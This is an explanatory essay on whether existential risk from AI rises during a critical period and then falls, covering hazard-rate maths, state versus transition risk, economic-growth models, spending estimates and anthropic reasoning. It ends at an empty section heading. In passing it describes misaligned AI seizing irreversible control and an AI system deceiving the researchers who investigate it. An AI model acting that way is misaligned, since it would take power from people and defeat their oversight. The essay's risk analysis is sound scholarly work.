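# Does AI Risk Fall After a Critical Period? The Evidence For and Against

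## What does it mean to say that AI risk peaks and then falls?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) includes catastrophes that would leave people alive, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or "a failed world with no way back". Another example, specific to AI, is an irreversible loss of control, after which AI systems decide what happens to humanity and people cannot take that power back. A disaster that killed billions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

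People who take this danger seriously disagree about how long it will last. Many expect it to rise as very capable systems arrive, then fall to a low level if humanity gets through that period. Others expect it to persist, to return with each new generation of systems, or to keep growing. The disagreement matters for policy because a society may accept some measures, such as a halt to training new systems, during a short emergency but could hardly sustain them for centuries.

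### Hazard and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month, year or century, if it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. The probability of surviving the period is e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, the twelve monthly figures add up to 0.12. The chance of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

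A hazard that never drops below some fixed level, however small, adds up without limit, and catastrophe then becomes all but certain given enough time. Anyone who hopes for a very long human future therefore needs the hazard to fall, and to fall fast enough that the sum stays finite. (The philosopher David Thorstad has modelled how far and how soon it would have to drop.)

### State risk and transition risk

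A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A transition risk, sometimes called a step risk, comes from moving to a new condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Asteroids are its example of a state risk. If nobody builds a way to deflect them, the chance that a large one hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. The danger from a transition risk begins when the transition does, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

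This is why a transition risk, unlike a state risk, can end by itself. Once the transition is complete, the danger it carried is over. A state risk keeps adding to the total danger until somebody changes the underlying condition, for instance by dismantling the weapons or building the deflection system. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about his book, concluded that people should address state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks "as sustainably as possible".

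*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a transition risk. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. In McAleese's picture, cumulative risk spikes when the first superintelligence appears and then stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or a superintelligence with the right goals prevents all later ones. He put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if someone had created such a system in 2022, and guessed that each further year of safety research would lower it by about one percentage point. Natural state risks, on Ord's figures, add only about 0.0001 percent a year. Delay would be an easy choice if those were the only other dangers, but human-made dangers, such as engineered pathogens, make it harder. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain,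 and they are better read as an illustration of the trade-off than as a measurement.

The flat line after McAleese's spike depends on the assumptions that only one transition matters and that it leaves behind a system both willing and able to remove every other threat. Either assumption could be wrong. If developers train a stronger system every year, and each has its own chance of going badly wrong, the risks from these separate steps add up over the decades much as a state risk would. A system that launches without incident may also leave a state risk behind, because someone could steal or misuse it for as long as it is in use.

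It also matters which AI danger is in question. At least four are in play, and they need not peak together.

- **Loss of control.** Misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, take power that people cannot recover. This looks most like a transition risk, with the danger concentrated around the first systems strong enough to succeed.
- **Misuse.** People use AI to do catastrophic harm, for example by designing a pathogen. This behaves more like a state risk, and it grows with the number of people who have access to a dangerous capability unless defences improve as well.
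- **Gradual loss of human influence.** People hand over work and decisions piece by piece until they can no longer take them back. There may be no spike at all here, only a slow build-up of the kind that some authors call accumulative risk.
- **Permanent concentration of power.** A small group uses AI to make its rule impossible to remove. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, describes a related possibility, a technology that lets those alive at the time preserve their values indefinitely.

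The risk of concentrated power could well peak later than the risk of losing control of AI, since a would-be ruler needs AI systems that obey. Progress on making AI controllable would reduce the risk of losing control but might increase the risk of concentrated power. "AI risk" is the sum of these risks, so even if each one peaks once and then falls, the total can rise and fall more than once.

### Four possible curves

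Most positions in the debate amount to claims about how the hazard rate changes over time, and four simple curves describe most of them.

The hazard might be low throughout. If so, AI systems will keep failing as they become more capable, but the failures will stay local and correctable. Precursors, which are smaller failures or near misses that share part of a catastrophe's causal chain, should not become more serious as the systems improve.

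AI risk might rise and then fall, which is the AI version of the time of perils hypothesis. If so, precursors should become more frequent and more severe for a while, then rarer, even as the systems get stronger and more people use them. Observers should also be able to find causes for the decline, such as control methods that carry over from one generation of systems to the next.

If risk rises to a lasting plateau, the pattern looks the same at first, but the decline never comes. Safety work keeps pace with capability without pulling ahead of it, so each generation of systems brings about as many close calls as the one before. People may feel that their world is stable, but if the plateau is at all high, one of these close calls will eventually become a catastrophe.

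Lastly, the hazard might keep rising. Near misses would get worse as capabilities improve, each fix would work for less time than the last, and more and more people would have access to dangerous systems.

The last three of these views are hard to tell apart early on, because in each of them the hazard rises at first. A growing number of incidents is only weak evidence against the view that the hazard is low throughout, because wider use and closer monitoring would produce more reports even if the danger stayed constant. Such growth does not help at all in predicting what follows the rise. A quiet period could mean that the hazard has passed its peak, but it could also be chance variation on a plateau or a gap between two generations of systems. The incident record will therefore probably not settle the question while the hazard is still rising, and much of the argument has to be about what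 would bring the hazard down and whether it is already having an effect.

### From the "time of perils" to the "acute risk period"

The idea that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period is older than the current concern about AI. Parfit (1984) wrote in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a part of *Reasons and Persons*, that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". MacAskill observes that Parfit's written work asserted this without argument, while discussing other topics. In 2011 Parfit restated the claim and added that the danger would pass. If people act wisely enough over the coming centuries, he wrote, they will survive the "most dangerous and decisive period" of their history, and their descendants could settle other parts of the galaxy. He did not give a reason until a 2015 talk in Oxford, where he said that settlements on other planets would guard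 against many of the disasters that could end human history on Earth.

The phrase "time of perils" comes from *Pale Blue Dot* (Sagan, 1994), in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a progression that might occur on many worlds. A species discovers the laws of nature and quickly acquires the power to alter its planet. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do "and safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Just before this passage, Sagan lists dangers that humanity created for itself. Nuclear weapons came in 1945, but no one understood the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, in the 1920s and 1930s, and researchers discovered the damage in 1974. Sagan inferred that other self-made dangers probably remain undiscovered.

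He also responded to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had argued that people should not expect to find themselves living at an extraordinary moment. Gott had calculated from the age of the species alone that humanity would probably last at least another 12 years and at most 8 million. Sagan replied that the present is extraordinary because the same technology had, for the first time, given one species the means both to destroy itself and to settle other worlds. He concluded that humanity's short-term prospects were worse than Gott's figures implied, but that its long-term prospects were better if it survived the short term.

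Ord estimated the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse at around 1 in 100 during the twentieth century, and existential risk at around 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. He put the risk from unaligned AI this century at about 1 in 10, by far the largest share of the total. He calls this period of high risk the Precipice, dates its start to the first atomic test, and argues that it can hardly last more than a few centuries. At a steady 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries, so the period must end with humanity either reducing the risk to a sustainable level or destroying itself.

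That argument shows only that a period of such high risk must end, not that the risk must fall. A hazard that stayed high would also end the period, by eventually causing the catastrophe. If power keeps outgrowing wisdom, Ord expects the risk to be higher next century, and higher again in each century after that. People have to bring the risk down, and he thinks they probably will.

MacAskill argues that the hypothesis requires the present danger to be unusual. If later periods are more dangerous, they may matter more than this one. If the danger stays high indefinitely, humanity cannot expect a long future, which removes much of the reason for treating the prevention of extinction as enormously valuable. He thinks it quite unlikely that the present is the most influential time ever, but he measures influence by how much good a given amount of resources can do, so his conclusion is not a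 forecast of the hazard rate.

Writers on AI often call the same idea the "acute risk period". It was central to the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2017) argued that to reach a good long-run future, humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what it wants without time pressure. On this view, the stable period can't begin until the acute risk period ends, and ending it requires a technology that reduces the risk. MIRI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the general abilities of a human being, to arrive before any other technology that could do this. The plan was therefore to build an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. Unlike Sagan, who looked to caution and spaceflight, MIRI wanted to end the danger with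 a safe version of the technology that causes it.

In 2023, MIRI changed its strategy and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its goal stayed the same, and it still wrote of a possible project "squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period".

The two phrases do not always mean the same thing. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* describes a period in which existential risk is unusually high, and reports the researcher Carl Shulman's view that the rate of risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. *Acute Risk Period*, a short entry on LessWrong, another discussion site, defines the period as the one in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation. Under this definition, the period would continue as long as a single act could do so, even if the chance of anyone committing it had shrunk to one in a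 billion. The first definition is more relevant to whether risk falls, because it is based on the level of risk.

### Three senses of "falling risk"

Somebody who says that AI risk is falling may be making any of three claims.

The simplest meaning is that the hazard rate itself is falling, so next year will be less dangerous than this one. This is a claim about the world, and it is the one the time of perils hypothesis depends on.

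Another is that less risk remains because part of the dangerous period has passed. Take again the year with a hazard of 1 percent a month, and suppose that the danger ends when the year does. In January the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent. After six months without one, the chance for the rest of the year is about 6 percent, although the monthly hazard has not changed. For any fixed hazard curve with a finite total, the amount still to come can only shrink as time passes, even if the hazard is rising and the worst month is still ahead. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a month with no end date, the risk ahead is the same after a century of survival as it was on the first day.

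The remaining claim is about people's estimates of the risk. Suppose researchers suspect that an AI system is deceiving them, investigate, and become convinced that it is not. Their estimate reasonably drops, but the system is no safer than before. Such estimates can rise again with new evidence, and good news about one system may be weak evidence about its successor.

These claims are easy to confuse because any of them can explain the same change in a published estimate. A forecaster who lowers their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 20 to 10 percent over a few years may think that the world has become safer, that part of the danger has passed, or that the first estimate was a mistake.

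## How low must the risk go, and could economic growth take it there?

The time of perils hypothesis needs the hazard rate itself to fall a long way, and David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works out how far. It shows that a very high existential risk usually undermines the case that reducing the risk is enormously valuable, because a civilisation that stays in danger does not have much of a future to save. Thorstad was answering people who argue that high risk makes reducing it enormously valuable, since humanity's whole future is at stake. Reducing the risk has enormous value only if the perilous period is short and the post-peril risk, meaning the hazard that remains afterwards, is very low.

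### Thorstad's model

Thorstad begins with a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries if r is 20 percent, and of almost a thousand if r is 0.1 percent.

Suppose this century's risk, r, falls by a fraction f and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival is worth v/r, which counts this century and the expected value of all later ones. Multiplying the two gives f·v, so a 10 percent cut is worth a tenth of a century's value whether r is high or low. When r is higher, the same percentage cut is more likely to save humanity, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel. Even a 10 percent cut in the risk of every century forever, starting from 20 percent,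 is worth only five-ninths of a century's value.

The time of perils version has two levels of risk. Humanity faces r for N centuries and a lower risk, r_l, in every century after that. Anyone who reaches the safer period can expect a future worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. The value of cutting this century's risk follows in three steps:

1. Without the cut, the chance of getting through the perilous period is (1 − r)^N.
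2. The cut lowers the first century's risk from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance becomes (1 − r + f·r)(1 − r)^(N−1).
3. The difference is f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1). Multiplied by V_SAFE, it gives the value of the better chance of reaching safety.

A further term, f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N], covers the extra time people can expect to live during the perilous period. It is at most f·v, so it hardly matters when the future is long.

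Take a risk of 20 percent a century for two centuries, and an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent. The chance of reaching safety rises from 64 to 65.6 percent. If the post-peril risk is 0.1 percent a century, V_SAFE is 999 centuries, and 1.6 percent of that is about 16 centuries. If the post-peril risk is 0.01 percent, the same action is worth about 160. (A sentence in the online draft attaches the figure of 160 to a risk of 0.1 percent, but the formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

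The table shows how the value of this action, in centuries of human life, changes with the length of the perilous period and the risk that follows it.

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The right-hand column barely changes with the post-peril risk, because almost nobody survives the perilous period. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

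So a pessimist who starts from 20 percent a century needs the risk to fall at least 200-fold, and preferably 2,000-fold, within a few centuries. Even at a constant 0.1 percent a century, humanity's chance of lasting another million years is about 1 in 22,000. At 0.01 percent, it is 37 percent. Some authors therefore think it is not enough for the risk to level off at a low rate.

### Why falling is not enough

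The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner state the stricter condition in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which is that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if cumulative risk over all future time is finite. They count only catastrophes that people cause, and cite an estimate that natural ones add a risk of less than 1 in 870,000 a year.

A hazard that falls forever can still fail this test. If a hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 20 years, its total is 0.01 × 20/ln 2, or about 0.29, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.29), or about 75 percent. But suppose the hazard in year t is 0.01/(1 + t/20). It also starts at 1 percent and reaches half a percent after 20 years, and it keeps falling, but more and more slowly. Its total by year t is 0.2 × ln(1 + t/20), which grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually.

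The two curves look almost the same at first. After 20 years, the chance of survival is 87 percent on both. After a century, it is 76 percent on the first and 70 percent on the second. After a thousand years, it is 75 and 46 percent, and after a million years, 75 and 11 percent. Nobody could tell which curve humanity was on from a few decades of falling risk, even if the risk were measured perfectly. To rule out the second, one would have to know why the risk was falling and whether the cause would keep working.

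Trammell and Aschenbrenner first treat the hazard as a function of technology alone. Cumulative risk is then a sum over levels of technology, where each level adds its hazard multiplied by the time humanity spends there. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it reduces the sum if the sum is finite, even when the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. If the sum is infinite, speed makes no difference to the eventual outcome.

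Stopping altogether is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then stays at its current level forever. The paper gives the example of a world returned to the technology of 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened often enough, one of them would presumably go wrong.

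They also give a case in which the result reverses. If safety improves with time, regardless of technology, then speeding up technology brings the dangers sooner but not the protection. In their example, a change in the pace of growth turns a finite total into an infinite one and removes any chance of survival. So the claim that faster is safer applies only when protection speeds up along with danger.

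### The existential risk Kuznets curve

None of this is a reason to expect the hazard to fall. Thorstad points out that pessimists attribute high risk to new technology, and that there will be much more technology in future, so their argument seems to imply that risk will rise. He examines three reasons to expect a fall anyway, and sets aside a fourth, that AI itself might end the danger.

One reason to expect a large fall in risk is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the drop required, and tries to make it more definite by asking what greater unity could achieve. A country with 5 percent of the world's population that began to act for all of humanity would have at most twenty times more reason to prevent extinction, far short of a thousandfold fall in risk. Another reason is that people will settle other planets. This would protect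 them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural dangers make up only a tiny part of the total risk on Ord's figures. An engineered pathogen or a hostile AI system that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too.

The remaining argument for the hypothesis, which Thorstad considers among the best, is that economic growth could lower the risk. The idea comes from environmental economics. Pollution may rise while a country industrialises and fall once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. Economists call this inverted U an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, and he and Trammell reworked it in the later version.

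In the Trammell and Aschenbrenner model, A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They choose a share, x, and actually consume A·x. The rest goes on safety, either as direct spending or as income that they give up by banning dangerous products and methods. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ (delta-bar) is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent α says how quickly better technology raises the danger, and β how quickly giving up consumption lowers it. The authors assume that β is larger than α. In their illustration α is 1 and β is 2, so a doubling of technology doubles the hazard if people take no precautions. If they keep their consumption where it was and put the whole gain into safety, x halves, x² falls to a quarter, and the hazard ends up at half its old level.

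How much people choose to spend on safety depends on two things that change as they get richer. As their consumption, C, rises, each further unit becomes worth less to them. The exponent γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the value of one further unit falls when C rises by 1 percent. The value of their future, V, rises because they have a better life to lose.

Raising consumption by 1 percent brings a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by β percent, at an expected cost proportional to β·δ·V. A sensible planner keeps raising consumption until the two are equal, which gives

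δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·V)

At first this balance cannot be reached, because people are so poor and the hazard is so small that any sacrifice for safety would do more harm than good. The planner leaves x at 1, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are wealthy enough for precautions to be worthwhile, the equation holds, and what happens to the hazard depends on γ.

If γ is greater than 1, the satisfaction people can get from consumption has a ceiling, so V has one too. As consumption grows, C^(1−γ) shrinks and the hazard falls exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, as in the slow curve of the previous example, and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consumption, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Survival is therefore possible only when γ is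 greater than 1. This condition is plausible, since macroeconomists commonly use values between 1 and 2, but they estimated those values from ordinary decisions about saving and work, not from choices about extinction.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that starts in 1949, with γ at 1.5 and growth at 2 percent a year. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. A sudden jump in technology worth ten years of growth would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

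By the paper's formula, the hazard in this simulation eventually falls by about 0.4 percent a year, so it halves roughly every 170 years. It would reach Thorstad's 0.1 percent a century about twelve centuries after the peak. That is fast enough for a danger of 0.1 percent a year, but not for an AI emergency that plays out over a few years or decades. The rate of decline is proportional to the growth rate, so if AI raised growth to 20 percent a year, the hazard would halve every 17 years, but it would also climb ten times faster before the peak.

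### When progress itself is the danger

The model so far treats danger as a state risk. If the danger instead comes from developing new technology, the hazard rate is also multiplied by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger at any moment but halves the time needed to reach the same level of technology, so the total risk stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to the "Russian roulette" model of the economist Charles Jones, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger. Developing the technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only leaving some of them undeveloped reduces it. If ζ is above 1, faster progress raises the total risk, and if ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers it.

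Risk can still rise and then fall in this version, because richer people still pay more for safety. Once people have begun to take precautions, faster progress also lowers cumulative risk over a wider range of ζ, because they take more care when the danger at any moment is greater. But this result relies on one set of precautions covering several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens does this however many laboratories are active, whereas safety equipment has to be installed in each laboratory. Testing new AI systems for dangerous behaviour is probably more like installing safety equipment, because each system needs its own tests. The paper describes the effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous.

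They revised the paper around the turn of 2026. In the new version (2025), they object to earlier work that assumes stagnation is perfectly safe when comparing it with growth, and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may be high. However, according to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then have an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

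2PM took this as a case against slowing down, arguing that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true of a permanent freeze, but at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a pause of a year or two would add only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. Whether the pause is worth it depends on what people do with the time.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this trade-off for AI. The model covers the takeoff period, when AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. AI models already in use create a state risk each month, and each gain in capability adds a step risk. Slowing down therefore increases the total state risk and leaves the total step risk unchanged, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account. Unlike in their account, safety research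 in Gan's model builds up knowledge over time that protects every later AI model.

Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, which puts the chance of irreversible loss of control at 75 percent if development runs at full speed. That corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386. A twelve-month pause at the start, while the systems are still fairly weak, adds only 0.018. The safety knowledge gained in those months cuts the rest from 1.386 to 0.493, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 40 percent. Gan set the productivity of safety research to reproduce the 40 percent that the AI Futures Project had guessed for a regulated takeoff, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work this well. It does show why the growth argument cannot settle the case for a pause, since delay can make the transition safer if protection comes mainly from research time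 but postpones safety if protection comes mainly from wealth.

### What drives the risk, and can money reduce it?

Thorstad directed his objections at Aschenbrenner's first model, in which risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. He argued that this model may suit climate change, where people cause harm by burning fuel to consume more, but that pessimists worry mainly about AI and engineered pathogens. Those dangers grow with knowledge and technical ability, so consuming less would do little to reduce them. A proof about consumption also need not hold for technology, which plays a different part in the equations.

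Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe their current model is robust to this criticism, and they are right on this narrow point. In that model, better technology directly raises the hazard if people keep consuming the same share of what they could, and the curve still bends downward. But this result depends on assuming that β is larger than α, which means that a society can always lower its risk by putting the gains from new technology into safety. They acknowledge that if this is false, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. They do not measure either exponent for AI or anything else. They choose values that give a hazard of 0.1 percent today and illustrate the model clearly.

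Thorstad also challenges this assumption, arguing that more workers and money do not always increase safety with existing technology, and that new safety technology can be dangerous. In his example, stockpiling food would help people survive an asteroid impact, but full protection requires a way to deflect large asteroids, which could also be used to push one towards the Earth. Ord and others think this misuse is a greater danger than the asteroids themselves. Something similar could be true of AI if research that makes systems easier to control also makes them more useful and so speeds up their development.

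The example shows that spending on one kind of safety can backfire, but it does not show that β is smaller than α overall. A society that finds deflection technology too dangerous can decline to build it and still spend more on vaccines or on testing AI systems. It can also give up some of the income that a dangerous technology would bring, which counts as safety spending in the revised model. Economic theory does not settle whether such measures can keep pace with the danger, which is an empirical question.

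### Do richer societies buy enough safety?

Thorstad also objects that the curve describes what a rational planner would do. Safety from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, whoever pays, so each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. Much of the benefit also goes to future people, who cannot vote.

Pollution is the nearest thing to a test. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger's *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995) compared urban air pollution and river pollution across countries with different incomes. Most of its measures, including sulphur dioxide, smoke and sewage contamination, got worse as poor countries began to grow and then improved, usually before income reached about $8,000 a person in 1985 dollars. Global carbon dioxide emissions, however, have kept rising as the world has grown richer. Many rich countries have cut theirs since the 2000s,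 but they started at far higher incomes. Thorstad notes that economists widely accept that the Kuznets effect will be too slow to prevent serious climate damage, though it may be enough to prevent the 10 to 20 degrees of warming that could threaten human survival.

Sewage and smoke mostly harm people who live near the source, and their own government can reduce the harm. The damage from carbon dioxide spreads across the world and lasts for generations, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and receives a small part of the benefit. Existential risk from AI creates similar incentives. Some of the improvement in rich countries may also have come from moving dirty industries abroad, which would not reduce a danger to everyone. The pollution record therefore supports the growth argument for local harms, but much less for global ones such as existential risk from AI.

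With the parameters of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, serious precautions would begin about a century later if each decision-maker spoke for a country with a twentieth of the world's people and counted only that country's losses. By then the hazard would be more than 1 percent a year. The chance of long-run survival would fall from about 65 percent to less than 5 percent. The hazard would still rise and then fall, and cumulative risk would still be finite, but humanity would be unlikely to survive long enough to see the hazard fall.

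Actual spending suggests that the world is some way from the best policy. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much people should pay to reduce AI risk if they cared only about their own lives. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones's baseline case assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which could be removed by spending money. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, he calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It is 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and at least 1 percent in most of the cases he considers.

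These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. He values removing all of the removable risk at about 0.6 of a year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to nearly 1.6 years' GDP. The calculation appears to measure the value of life in years of income and the spending in decades of income. With the same units for both, the 8.3 percent figure would correspond to a risk of about 5 percent rather than 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent risk would not justify any spending on selfish grounds alone. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though not for the next ten years in particular. So the case for large spending still holds for people who accept such estimates or give some weight to future generations.

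One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort that matters in their model, because it leaves out income lost to regulation and work done mainly to prevent smaller disasters. Spending on AI safety has grown since then, but even a hundred times Ord's figure would be only $10 billion, or about 0.03 percent of US GDP. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the far future, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

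Greater wealth may not close this gap. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first version, observed that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that this fear does not fade as they get richer. If so, a rich country in an arms race may behave much like a poor one. The danger can also weaken the motive to reduce it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to enjoy the results of long-term investment, including investment in safety. The same effect appears in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations, where V is smaller when people expect the risk to stay high. Confidence that the danger will pass would therefore raise the amount worth spending to get through it.

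## Can forecasts, or years without a catastrophe, show that the risk is falling?

No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, and each year without one is slight evidence against a very high annual risk. This record is even weaker evidence about whether the risk is rising or falling.

### What quiet years can show

If the hazard rate is a constant λ per year, the chance of going T years without a catastrophe is e^(−λT). Statisticians commonly rule out any λ that would have made such a record less than 5 percent likely, which happens when λT exceeds about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on λ is therefore about 3/T.

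The four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 have passed without a catastrophe, but they rule out only a hazard above about 0.75 a year, at which a catastrophe within any given year would be more likely than not. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks the hazard is that high. Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, would lower the bound to about 4 percent a year, but the programs of 1956 could not have ended civilisation, so their safety record is irrelevant. Thorstad's pessimist needs the risk after the perilous period to be 0.1 percent a century or less. Establishing that from years without a catastrophe alone would take about 300,000 of them, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

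This bound assumes a constant hazard, which is the point in dispute. The chance of a period without a catastrophe depends only on the cumulative risk over that period. Over a decade, the cumulative risk is 5 percent whether the hazard rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year or falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1. Either way, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 95 percent, so such a decade is not evidence that the hazard is falling rather than rising.

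People's estimates of the hazard can fall a good deal over years without a catastrophe, even if the hazard itself is constant. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be a constant 1 percent a year or a constant 0.01 percent, which makes their average estimate 0.505 percent. A century without a catastrophe is 37 percent likely at the higher hazard and 99 percent likely at the lower one. After living through such a century, they should put the chance of the higher hazard at about 27 percent, which lowers their average estimate to about 0.28 percent a year. Four years without a catastrophe would lower it only from 0.505 to 0.495 percent.

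### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Some researchers doubt that even this small revision is legitimate, since nobody would be around to record the opposite result. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider a catastrophe that had a probability P of happening during some past period, and that humanity had a probability Q of surviving if it did. People alive today know that humanity survived. Given that knowledge, the chance that the catastrophe lies somewhere in their past is

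PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. If people are alive to look back, the chance that the catastrophe happened is only about 9 percent. People who estimated the danger from their own history would therefore underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that the historical record gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of history that no survivor can see. For example, nobody will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre object that hit the Earth in the last million years, however common such objects may be.

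Physicists had a similar worry when they asked whether a new particle collider might destroy the planet. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues that life's survival for nearly four billion years does not show that cosmic disasters are rare, because every observer will find that their own species has survived. The paper instead uses the date when the Earth formed. If disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, but humanity does not. That limits the rate to about one sterilising event per habitable planet per billion years. The method works only for dangers from outside a civilisation, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space, and nobody has a comparable sample of civilisations that built AI.

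In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the idea of a bias and the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias. An investor who studies only the funds that are still trading wrongly treats them as typical of all funds. Someone reasoning about their own survival need not make that mistake, because they can ask how likely survival was on each hypothesis, and it was less likely if the hazard was high. In an example that the philosopher John Leslie made famous, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every shot misses. The prisoner could not have lived to observe the other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

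Thomas's argument is stronger, and even one of the models in *Anthropic Shadow* supports it. In that model, a disaster strikes with unknown probability α in each of N periods, and each disaster is lethal with unknown probability β. The probability of seeing no disasters at all is (1 − α)^N, which is higher when α is lower. If all values of α are equally likely at first, four periods without a disaster lower the average estimate of α from 50 percent to about 17 percent. Survivors therefore learn something about how often disasters happen, but nothing about how deadly they are, because they have never seen one.

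More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose that people should take account of everything they know about themselves, while treating themselves as one draw from a wider population. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and doesn't know the population of either Wales or the United States. If she starts out thinking that either country is equally likely to have more people, the fact that she was born in Wales should raise her probability that Wales does to three in four. (In real life, other evidence would overwhelm this.) By the same reasoning, having survived is some evidence that a large share of those in a similar position survive.

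Whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference for AI. If it does, four years without a catastrophe change the estimate in the example above by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Failures that stopped short

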